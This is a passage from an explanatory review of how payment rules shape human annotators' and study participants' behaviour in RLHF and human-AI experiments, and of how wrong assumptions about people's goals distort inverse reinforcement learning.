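On close questions, the expert can barely tell the two annotators apart. For three of the four real data sets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would need to check 100 to 500 answers per annotator, even if the checker knew exactly how the population's preferences were divided. An annotator might produce only 1,000 answers a week. A company that could pay for that much expert time could have the experts do the annotation instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

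Repeated questions can fail to catch careless people. The model assumes that such people answer at random, but someone who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly consistent and hardly has to read anything. Paying people for consistency gives them a reason to adopt a rule like this. The check works best on annotators who don't know about it, which makes it awkward as a basis for pay.

The company also has to decide how the result of the check affects pay. It can give a bonus to anyone who answers consistently on at least a certain number of the repeated questions, or pay a little for each consistent pair. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see η directly. With n repeated questions, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus and 1/n for the linear payment. Increasing n from 100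 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size with the bonus and to 25% with the linear payment.

The bonus does worse because annotators respond to the threshold. If they are sure to pass, they can save effort by being a little less careful, and they keep doing so until their chance of passing is only just high enough. Some then fail through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that risk. In the same model, annotators who didn't mind risk would behave ideally with a linear payment and a single check, if the payment for passing it was large enough.

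These results come from mathematics and simulation, and nobody in the study worked under either contract. The model also assumes that annotators take only one kind of care. A real annotator might check carefully which answer is politer but never check which is true, just as the teacher could neglect discussion to raise test scores.

### Questions with known answers

Companies can also mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look just like the others. A wrong response is weak evidence of carelessness if the answer is debatable, and people who can spot the golden questions can be careful on those alone.

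They find suitable questions with a reward model, a program trained on earlier human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They pick the pairs for which its predictions are most confident, and suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of the six data sets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of its most confident tenth of pairs.

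They then recruited 90 people online to judge which of two answers was safer. Each person saw nine pairs, including two golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment if they got both golden questions right. For 45 people, the golden questions looked ordinary. For the other 45, the researchers added a sentence to each golden question to tell people that it was an attention check and which response to select. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

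| Type of golden question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly marked as a check | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. But that 4-point difference is less than a third of one question out of seven, so it is weak evidence that disguise matters. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the chance to earn it. It does show that golden questions help to identify careful people, so a company can give them more work or rely more on their choices.

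Requiring annotators to answer every golden question correctly works badly with very few or very many golden questions. Someone who tosses a coin on a fifth of the questions gets each golden question right 90% of the time. With two golden questions, they would get both right 81% of the time, so they would lose only about a fifth of the bonus on average. With 20, they would get all of them right only 12% of the time, but a careful person who slips on 2% of questions would lose the bonus a third of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. With that many, it makes more sense to allow a few mistakes.

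Very easy golden questions can catch people who aren't reading, but are also much less likely to catch people who read quickly and go with their first impression. The same paper describes annotators whose care acts like the rationality level β, so less careful people make more mistakes on close questions but still get obvious ones right. The reward model gave each golden answer in the experiment a probability above 99.99%. If a careful person chose it that often, someone with half the β would still choose it about 99% of the time, but would split about 60/40 on a question that splits careful people 70/30.

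Another drawback of choosing golden questions with a reward model is that the model was trained on earlier annotators' judgements, so the bonus rewards people for agreeing with those annotators. If they shared a mistake, such as trusting confident answers too much, the check could penalise people who notice it.

### Annotators with aims of their own

Even a careful annotator has to decide what the standard means. One question in the golden-question experiment asked for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer denied that any legal way existed, while the other suggested options such as public-domain works and educational licences. The instructions defined the safer answer as the one less likely to harm or offend society. A conscientious annotator could choose the first answer because it is more cautious, or the second because it tells people how to stay within the law.

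Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They borrow the idea from law, where judges have discretion when rules conflict or don't settle a case. Written principles for AI systems have the same gaps. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict when someone asks for medical details. The annotator then decides which matters more, so two annotators can follow the same instructions and still pursue different rewards.

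Some annotators may use this freedom to influence the finished model. These strategic annotators push it consistently in one direction, and may do so extremely carefully, whereas the noise from lazy annotators partly averages out over many people.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how people can benefit from exaggerating their preferences. In a simple version of its example, Ann cares only about technical detail, Bob cares only about plain language, and the company wants the answer with the highest total value to both.

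| | Detail | Plain language | Total value if Ann is honest | Total value if Ann claims to hate plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | ½ | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | 0 + ½ = ½ |
| Answer B | ¾ | 0 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ |

If Ann and Bob are both honest, the company picks answer A. If Ann instead chooses as though she dislikes plain language as much as she likes detail, she appears to get nothing from A, and the company picks B. Ann gains ¼ and Bob loses ½. In the worst case, a single annotator can use this trick to make the result almost worthless to the group, even if everyone else is honest.

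A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any such method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average value. With ten annotators, that is at most a tenth. The proof treats the choice of an AI's behaviour as an election. By a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person's wishes or choose only between two fixed alternatives. The first works badly when everyone else wants the opposite, and the second when nobody likes either alternative.

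They compromise by estimating how much each annotator values each feature and using the median instead of the average. If three people weight plain language at 0, 1 and 1, the average is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the first person then claims a weight of −10, the average falls to −2.67 but the median stays at 1. To allow for errors in the estimates, the method judges each possible behaviour by its worst plausible median value. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imperfect, but the limit on what a person can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes.

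The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the AI's behaviour can combine the features in any proportions. Real answers often can't, since adding technical detail tends to make the language less plain. Even when everyone is honest, the median ignores how strongly people at the extremes feel. A developer would accept this drawback only if strategic annotation were a serious threat, and the paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how common strategic annotation is.

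Experiments suggest that many people care what an AI learns from them, though someone who labels thousands of answers for a flat rate probably has little interest in manipulating the model. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the money-splitting game in which people can reject a mean offer at their own expense. The offers came from people or from an AI, and some participants were told that their responses would train an AI. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants played differently when they thought they were training an AI. The title of an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, describes the change.

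These participants gave up money to influence how an AI would later treat people, rather than acting out of laziness or self-interest. That is a private motive in the sense used here, and it appeared only because of what the researchers planned to do with the data. Suppose someone normally accepts $1 out of $10 but rejects it when training an AI. The rejection would mislead a developer who wants to predict how people bargain, but it may be closer to what a developer who wants a fair AI needs, because the person is showing how they think one ought to play.

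The change also lasted. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024) reported that participants who came back two or three days later still played the same way, even after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit. This matters for calibrating a model of a person in one task and using it in another, because people may carry over the goal of the earlier task even after a researcher tells them to drop it.

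### Paying people to decide with an AI's help

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have a similar problem. They might ask online workers to play a doctor or a judge, whose mistakes would matter a great deal, and offer a small bonus to make the workers care.

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies published up to November 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. Twelve discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how the researchers had explained the incentives to participants. Eight didn't mention incentives. Some researchers may have planned their payments carefully and left out the details, but readers still can't judge what the participants were trying to do.

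The payment rules varied widely. In one study, participants earned $1 plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% of the answers right. That is a large incentive for someone who expects to score about 65%, but someone who is sure of scoring 80% or has no hope of passing has no reason to try harder. In another study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus for thorough work, and then paid it to everyone. People respond to the payment they expect, so this needn't have spoiled the results. But workers who find out may not believe the next researcher's payment rule.

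#### A bonus for thinking independently

People often follow an AI's advice when their own judgement would be better, and researchers usually blame misplaced trust. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, point out that it can also be a sensible response to the payment. Let a be the probability that the AI is right and h the probability that the person would be right without it. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β (here a penalty, not the rationality level), and working out an answer takes effort worth λ, the person does best to follow the AI whenever

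a ≥ h − λ/(γ + β)

Someone who finds thinking costly should therefore follow an AI that they know is less accurate than they are. The proposed remedy is an extra payment θ for working out the right answer independently, which changes the condition to

a ≥ h + (θh − λ)/(γ + β)

If θ equals λ/h, the last term disappears, and the person follows the AI exactly when it is at least as accurate as they are.

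Setting θ correctly is difficult because λ and h differ between people and tasks. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time without the AI, and the effort of answering is worth 1p to them. If a correct answer earns 6p and there is no penalty for a wrong one, they should follow any AI that is right at least 43% of the time. If a correct answer earns 3p, or 6p when they reach it independently, they should follow the AI only if it is right at least 87% of the time. Their beliefs about the AI are the same in both cases, so a researcher who took their choices as a measure of trust would overestimate it under the first payment rule and underestimate it under the second.

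Holstein and colleagues tested three payment rules on 180 people, 60 per rule. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or identify the object themselves. One group was paid 6p per correct answer. Another was paid 3p per correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to identify the object themselves. The third was paid 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for identifying objects themselves when the AI wasn't confident.

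| | 6p, no bonus | 3p, plus 3p for solving any photo | 3p, plus 6p for solving photos where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy on all photos | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
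| Photos completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people clicked "accept", but changed their answers much less. Some participants admitted choosing "solve" when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the bonus. The second row of the table overstates how often this happened, because it also counts people who worked out the answer honestly and agreed with the AI. On photographs where the AI usually did better, people with a bonus accepted its advice much less often, yet their accuracy rose. Many were probably still taking the advice and reporting that they hadn't, which would explain this result.

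The targeted bonus looks better than the general one, especially on photographs where people usually do better than the AI. Holstein and colleagues report very small p-values for the differences in accuracy, but the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and chance can easily produce a gap that small between groups of 60 people. Even the 7-point gain on photographs where people do better than the AI is a quarter of a standard deviation. Acceptance fell by more than a standard deviation, which is much more convincing. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that payment changes what people say they are doing, but weaker evidence that it improves their decisions.

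#### Ten cents for a correct answer

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied how well people answer questions with a chatbot's help. They had people answer multiple-choice questions from a standard AI test, answering some alone and others after talking to a chatbot. In real life, people who ask a chatbot something usually want to know the answer. To imitate this motivation, the researchers considered adding a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer to the basic payment of $5.

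The researchers worried that the bonus would also tempt people to look up answers elsewhere, so they ran two pilot studies. The first had 100 participants and no bonus. The second had 60 participants, who answered only mathematics questions and could earn the bonus. They compared average accuracy for each combination of three levels of mathematics, three chatbots and three ways of answering. Accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of the 27 combinations, and about 3 percentage points higher overall.

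Tossing a coin 27 times would give at least 19 heads less than 3% of the time. But the same people contributed to several comparisons, so these results are less independent than coin tosses. The researchers also ran the pilots one after the other and didn't assign people to them at random, so the second group may have been a little better at mathematics. However, conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer in the second pilot, which suggests that people were trying harder.

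A small effect is roughly what one would expect with so little money at stake. With four options, a guess earns 2.5 cents on average, so being certain of the answer adds at most 7.5 cents. At the basic rate of 20 cents a minute, that would pay for about 23 more seconds of thought.

Chang and colleagues found no sign of widespread cheating. Accuracy hadn't risen implausibly, and people still did worse with the weakest chatbot, which they wouldn't have done if they had been using a better one. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. The researchers had also made participants promise several times not to use outside tools. For the main study, with 650 people, they kept the bonus and stopped people from copying the text of the questions. A bonus for correct answers rewards looking them up as much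 as working them out. Researchers who offer stronger incentives have to do more to stop people from earning them in ways that defeat the purpose of the study.

### Human scores as a yardstick

Studies like this also allow a comparison between people's scores and an AI system's score on the same questions. In the main ChatBench study, people in the group assigned GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 41% of the high-school mathematics questions right when working alone. GPT-4o got 85% right when it received the full question and could answer freely. People's scores depend on effort as well as ability, so such a comparison is not a pure measure of what people can do.

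The college mathematics questions show how uncertain the human score can be. People working alone got 28% right in the group assigned to GPT-4o and 40% in the group assigned to a weaker chatbot, although neither group had any help with these answers. Random guessing would give 25%. The lower score could mean that the questions were too hard for almost everyone, or that people guessed on difficult questions because the 7.5 cents wasn't worth the effort. The difference between the groups may be luck. The weaker chatbot scored 41% on its own, which would look far better than the human score in one group and about equal to it in the other.

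Recruiting experts reduces this problem. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, Wijk and colleagues (2024) collected 71 attempts by 61 experts, who had eight hours for each attempt. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%. They had relevant skills and evidently put in real work. But a zero is still hard to interpret, because an expert who spent all eight hours on an ambitious idea that needed ten would get the same score as one who lost interest partway through.

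The payment rule affects which of these is more likely. Suppose an expert is three hours into a problem and thinks they have a 10% chance of solving it in the remaining five. If they earn only a $200 prize for success, staying is worth $20 on average, so leaving would be sensible. If they earn an hourly wage regardless of the result, they have a reason to stay but not to try hard. Paying them for each improvement in their score keeps them working but favours small, safe gains over more ambitious ideas. The same expert could therefore get a different score under each rule, which would change how capable an AI system seems by comparison.

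Payment also matters when researchers measure time instead of scores. METR, the research organisation that created RE-Bench, later began to describe AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) based these times on successful human attempts. If people on an hourly wage take two hours over a job they could do in one, the task counts as twice as long, and an AI system that completes it looks more capable. Leaving out failed attempts can have the opposite effect, because people who give up would often have taken the longest. A bonus for finishing quickly would discourage dawdling, but it might also make more people give up on the hardest tasks.

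A researcher can narrow down the reasons for a low human score by recording how people spend their time, asking those who stop why they stopped, and offering a random half of the participants a much larger reward. If the larger reward raises scores a lot, the original scores partly measured effort. If people work longer but do no better, as the best-paid students in Nairobi did, lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation.

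## How a wrong assumption about the goal distorts the inferred model

An expert who abandons a hard problem because the pay isn't worth it can look like someone who couldn't solve it. An analyst can make the same kind of mistake about people who understand the points, want them and plan well, but also care about something else.

Take the earlier choice between a short path that may end in a pit and a safe path worth 4 points. This time the person thinks the short path has a 12% chance of ending in the pit. The rules take away 10 points for a fall, but this person dislikes falling as much as losing 30. To them, the short path is worth

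8(1 − 0.12) − 32 × 0.12 = 8 − 40 × 0.12 = 3.2

so they take the safe one. An analyst who assumes that the pit costs 10 values the short path at 8 − 20p and concludes that the person believes p is above 0.2.

More data makes the analyst more confident without correcting the mistake. If the person is noisily rational and makes the choice many times, the estimate of p settles at 0.24, twice the true figure, because 20 × 0.24 equals 40 × 0.12. The analyst's model then predicts the person's choices perfectly, even if the safe path becomes longer or shorter, because the short path is worth 3.2 under both explanations.

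When the assumed reward leaves something out, the inferred beliefs or planner are generally distorted to compensate. As Rawat and Rust explain, choices reveal only the differences in value between actions. An analyst with the wrong reward can usually still match those differences by adjusting whatever else the model allows to vary. In the example, the analyst adjusted the belief about the pit. If the analyst had fixed p at 0.12 and fitted only the noise, the best fit would have been completely random choice, because the person usually takes the path that the model rates as worse.

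Some motives can be left out of the assumed goal without distorting the inferred model. Suppose a walker likes each metre of climbing as much as they dislike each metre of descent. All routes between the same two places have the same net climb, so this motive adds the same amount to each route's reward and changes no choices. Rawat and Rust describe a family of such changes to a reward, which computer scientists call reward shaping. They warn that rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of rules can produce different behaviour under another. For example, the walker's taste for climbing would matter if the routes ended at different heights.

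### Effort, curiosity and caution

A dislike of effort can look like short-sightedness. Suppose a player can collect 6 points after one move or 10 points after five, and moving doesn't reduce their score. Someone who finds each move as unpleasant as losing 1.2 points values the near prize at 4.8 and the far one at 4, so they take the near one. An analyst who ignores effort might conclude that the player doesn't look five moves ahead, or that each move of delay makes a prize at least 12% less attractive to them. If the game carried the player to the far prize automatically, they would wait for it, but the analyst's model would predict that they'd still take the near one.

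Curiosity can look like random error if we assume that people care only about points. Suppose someone who did care only about points would choose the better of two routes 88% of the time. If the routes differ by 2 points, this implies a rationality level β of about 1. But on another 15% of trials, the person takes the worse route to see what is there, which reduces the share to 73% and the fitted β to about 0.5. The order of the choices could distinguish curiosity from error, because curiosity should fade as both routes become familiar, while random slips should continue.

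Risk aversion can look like pessimism, as with the participant who took a sure 40 points because each extra dollar was worth less to them. Conversely, an analyst may think that someone who enjoys gambling is overconfident about winning.

Real data contain evidence of this kind of absorption. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) reanalysed experiments in which people used a mouse to follow a moving target on a screen, a task researchers use to measure how precisely people see the target. An earlier analysis had modelled only perception, so it treated people's failures to keep up with the target as failures to see it. Its estimates of perceptual uncertainty were much larger than those from a standard test in which people made simple choices about similar targets.

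People may also lag behind because moving takes effort, because their hands are unsteady, or because they have the wrong idea of how the target moves. Straub and Rothkopf allowed for all of these. Their model assumes that a person tries to minimise

sum of [ (distance from target)² + c × (size of movement)² ]

where c is the private cost of moving. If movement cost people nothing, the fitted c would be close to zero. In simulations, leaving out this cost and the variability of movement made people's eyesight seem worse than it was. In data from three published experiments, models that included these factors explained people's movements much better than a model of perception alone.

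The researchers had a separate measurement of perception from the standard test, which most analysts lack. Without it, they might have mistaken the inflated estimates for a fact about eyesight.

### Using a faulty model to infer new goals

The mistake carries over when the analyst uses the model to infer a new goal. Suppose the analyst who believes that p is 0.24 watches the same person choose between the same two paths, but with a prize of unknown value G at the end instead of 10 points. A fall also means missing the prize, so a more valuable prize makes the person choose the safe path more often. With σ = 1, the log odds of the safe path are really

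(G + 30) × 0.12 − 4

but the analyst interprets them as

(G + 10) × 0.24 − 4

The analyst's solution for G is half the true value plus 5. If the prize is worth 10 to the person, the analyst correctly infers 10, so a check on the original task would reveal no error. If it is worth 30, the analyst infers 20. A program that used this estimate to help the person would give up the prize for any alternative worth more than 20.

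In this example, a large mistake about the pit led to a moderate mistake about the prize. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how large the second mistake can be in general. They describe the unknown reward with one or more numbers, θ, and infer the θ that makes the recorded actions most likely under an assumed model of the person. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence, which is the average of

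log(true probability of an action / its probability under the model)

over the actions the person takes. The error is zero if the model is exactly right. If someone takes the safe path 69% of the time and the model predicts 60%, it is about 0.017.

#### The worst case

Hong and colleagues first prove that in tasks with a continuous range of actions, for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The squared error in θ can exceed half its maximum.

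In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better if θ is near 0, and high numbers if θ is near 1. The person's θ is near 0, but they have a strange fondness for a tiny range of numbers around 1. The analyst sees one choice, which happens to be 1, and infers that θ is near 1. The analyst's model is still almost exactly right, because the range is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number in it.

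The same narrowness makes the result less worrying, because this person would almost never produce the data that misled the analyst. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they built the person's quirk around the recorded actions and that this is unlikely in practice.

#### A bound on the average error

Their more encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Imagine plotting the log of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. An action that becomes less attractive as θ rises therefore can't become attractive again as θ rises further. Under this condition,

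average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The analyst chooses the θ that best fits the behaviour under the assumed model. With plenty of data, the true θ fits almost as well, because the model is nearly right when θ has its true value. If the fit gets worse quickly as θ moves away from its best value, the chosen θ must be close to the true one.

If c is 1 and the model error is 0.02, the typical error in θ is at most 0.2. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the model error reduces the limit on the typical error in θ by only about 29%.

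The guarantee is much weaker when c is small. For a noisily rational choice between two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better option. This is 0.25 when the person chooses each option half the time, but about 0.01 when they choose the better one 99% of the time. When someone almost always chooses the same option, their choices show which option they prefer but give little information about how strongly, so a small model error can change the inferred strength a lot.

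The condition can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could have a low or high θ, and a slight error in the model could lead the analyst to infer the wrong one.

They also calculate how much a false belief can contribute to the model error. Their limit is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

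where γ is the discount factor. In their own grid simulations, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, this is 100,000 times the error in beliefs. Even a tiny false belief therefore leaves the formula with almost nothing useful to guarantee. The case for optimism rests mainly on what happened in their experiments.

#### Simulations and ten people

In the grid simulations, a simulated person could take a dangerous route past lava to a goal worth 3, or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of these people underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about the future. The analyst inferred the goal's value while assuming they had neither bias. On all three maps, small errors in the analyst's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred value, which grew more slowly than the model errors.

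Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of *Lunar Lander* where the analyst had to infer where the landing pad was. Some simulated players misjudged how powerful the thrusters were, while others were still learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten people, apparently colleagues, and trained a program to imitate their combined play. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model that assumed near-perfect play and gradually mixed in more of the imitation. The inferred location of the pad became more accurate as the model became more like the real players, and there was no sign that a small model error could cause a very large mistake.

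Hong and colleagues moved their model straight towards the right answer, but researchers studying human behaviour usually correct one assumption at a time. Suppose the analyst in the pit example learns that the person believes p is 0.12 but still assumes that their reward for a fall is −10. The model now predicts that the person will take the safe path 17% of the time, when they actually take it 69% of the time. Correcting the belief has made the predictions worse, because the wrong belief had compensated for the dislike of the pit that the model left out.

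The test also combined ten people into one average player, and the location of the pad was the only unknown part of the reward. People's private motives, such as enjoying speed, would have become part of the imitation.

#### Does a small error in the model stay small?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear how often strong log-concavity holds, and that the squared distance between two rewards is a poor measure of how different they are. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance from the original without changing which behaviour is best, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close together even though the best behaviour under one is the worst under the other.

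Their measure runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only if the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order. They prove that any mistake, however small, about how much the person discounts the future or about the rules of the world can lead to an error of at least 0.5 on this measure.

Suppose someone is indifferent between 1,000 points today and 1,010 tomorrow, a discount factor of about 0.99. An analyst who assumes 0.98 will infer that tomorrow's option is worth about 1,020 points to them. The error is only 10 points in 1,000, but it could hide or reverse all of the person's smaller preferences.

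A wrong rationality level is harmless by this measure, because it only scales the inferred reward up or down. This is consistent with the earlier finding that assuming too high a β is dangerous. Skalse and Abate assume that the analyst knows the person's complete policy and that the person is noisily rational, so a few unlucky slips can't mislead the analyst.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate ask what an analyst can guarantee when almost any reward is possible, while Hong and colleagues test what usually happens when the analyst needs to find only one number. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is among those left. A later analysis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argues that no realistic model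 of behaviour will be free of error. If so, an analyst should keep the list of possible goals short and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences.

### Biases that make goals easier to infer

A person's mistakes don't always make their goals harder to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of bias by changing different parts of the Bellman equation. For example, a smaller discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. An observer who knew the exact type and strength of the person's bias then tried to infer which of 64 possible rewards they were pursuing.

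After 30 moves, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the observer inferred the reward better from the biased planner than from a perfect one. The exception was a bias in which losses count for more than gains and large amounts count for less than their face value. Other strengths of those seven biases often made inference worse.

Biases can help an observer infer a planner's reward, because a perfect planner may behave the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but swung off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Out of four possible rewards, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 50% after watching the short-sighted driver, but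 only 25% after watching the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing.

Noise can help too, because how often a noisily rational person takes the better of two options shows how strongly they prefer it.

These benefits depend on having the right model. When the observer assumed noisy rationality with β = 10 for everyone, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. A short-sighted person may take a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and the observer will conclude that they value the two about equally. The comparison put noisy rationality at some disadvantage, because the observer didn't fit β to each person, whereas Ghosal and colleagues did.

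An approximate model was often good enough. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength usually gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. Even mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another did relatively little harm.

A wrong assumption about the goal is dangerous partly because it can lead an analyst to attribute the wrong type of bias to a player. Suppose the analyst classifies a player who finds moves tiring as short-sighted. When the player later takes a nearby prize, the analyst will infer little about how much the player values more distant ones, because a short-sighted player wouldn't have considered them. In fact, the player considered them and decided they weren't worth the walk.

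### Testing whether people pursue the specified reward

To detect a private motive, a researcher has to change the specified reward and see whether people's behaviour changes as the model predicts. Checking how well the model fits can't reveal the motive, since the faulty model of the pit fitted perfectly.

Suppose the safe path now takes 8 steps and σ is 1. The table shows how often each of three people would take that path. All three behave identically until the researcher changes the points.

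| Points | Believes 24%, no private motive | Believes 12%, fixed extra dislike of the pit worth 20 points | Believes 12%, counts the pit penalty three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Pit penalty raised from 10 to 20 | 77% | 50% | 92% |
| Prize raised from 10 to 20 | 77% | 50% | 50% |
| All points doubled, including the cost of steps | 8% | 1% | 8% |

Raising the pit penalty separates all three people. About 30 choices from each person would usually be enough to distinguish 77% from 50%. Doubling every number, which is like doubling the rate of pay, identifies the person with the fixed dislike but doesn't separate the person who triples the penalty from the one with no private motive.

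Raising the prize is the best way to measure the belief. Ten extra points increase the log odds of choosing the safe path by 10p, which is 2.4 for the first person and 1.2 for the other two. This works only if people value the prize at its stated number of points. If someone valued it at twice that number, the researcher would infer twice the true p.

#### Predicting behaviour under new rewards

With a larger set of tasks, a researcher can fit the model under some rewards and use it to predict behaviour under others. Many studies hold back some of a person's choices for testing, but this doesn't help if those choices come from the same reward. The analyst who believes that p is 0.24 would pass that test but fail when the prize changed. Ghosal and colleagues come closer to the test a researcher needs by fitting β on four rewards and applying it to a fifth.

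The new rewards should change how strongly the points compete with the other motives the researcher suspects. For example, if people may be avoiding tiring tasks, some tasks should offer the larger prize for fewer moves. If the model still predicts behaviour well, that is evidence only against motives that would have changed the result.

A bad prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but it may not be the assumed goal. People might have learned more about the task, become tired, or missed the change in the points. Switching back and forth between rewards helps to separate the effects of learning and tiredness, which build up over time, from a response to the points, which should appear and disappear as the rewards switch. Comprehension checks can show whether people missed the change.

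#### Measuring private motives separately

Choices with stated odds can measure how much someone dislikes the pit, as well as their caution or taste for exciting moves. On the original paths, someone who cares only about points should switch to the safe path when the stated risk passes 20%. The person who dislikes the pit as much as losing 30 points would switch at 10%. The researcher can then use the 30-point loss when inferring that person's beliefs in tasks where the screen doesn't give the odds.

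Effort has to be measured differently, for example by offering to move the marker automatically for a price and seeing how much the person will pay. Removing all the points would show what people do for their own reasons, but they may behave differently when nothing is at stake, as the unpaid students in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment did.

Asking people about their motives can suggest what to test, but it can't establish what those motives are. Chan and colleagues point out that interpreting people's reports of their rewards requires assumptions about how biases affect those reports, which is partly why they used simulations. A separate measurement may also not apply to the original task, because a pit with clearly stated odds may frighten someone less than one with unknown odds.

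### Fitting motives and beliefs together

When researchers can't measure people's private motives beforehand, they can try to infer motives and beliefs together. One method, inverse rational control, assumes that a person or animal acts rationally according to their own model of the world, even if that model is wrong.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the method on a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable hints about whether a box contained any. The animal overestimated how often food appeared, assuming rates of 20% and 15% per time step for the two boxes when the true rates were 15% and 10%. It gained 1 from food and 0.2 from resting between the boxes, and lost 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.2 for each step of travel.

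The method starts with a guess at the animal's costs and its beliefs about the rules. It uses this guess to estimate how likely the animal thought food was at each moment, then adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeats. Wu and colleagues report that the method recovered the animal's internal model and its reward.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the method makes strong assumptions that rule out most of the rival explanations:

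- The animal plans rationally given its beliefs, apart from a small amount of random choice. The method therefore doesn't have to infer an unknown planner.
- Both the animal and the researcher know how the task works in general. The animal can be wrong only about a few numbers, such as how often food appears, and those numbers stay the same throughout.
- The researcher has a complete list of the costs and rewards that might matter.
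- Food is always worth 1. Without a fixed unit, doubling all the rewards and the noise would leave behaviour unchanged.

The task's design also helps distinguish the penalty for pressing the button from beliefs about food, because the penalty is the same at both boxes but food can appear at different rates. A general reluctance to press suggests a high penalty, whereas a preference for one box suggests a belief that food appears there more often.

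Economists make a similar assumption when they treat the reward for one action in each situation as known and infer the rewards for the other actions from it. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous". If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly even though the other inferred rewards and the predictions under new rules are wrong.

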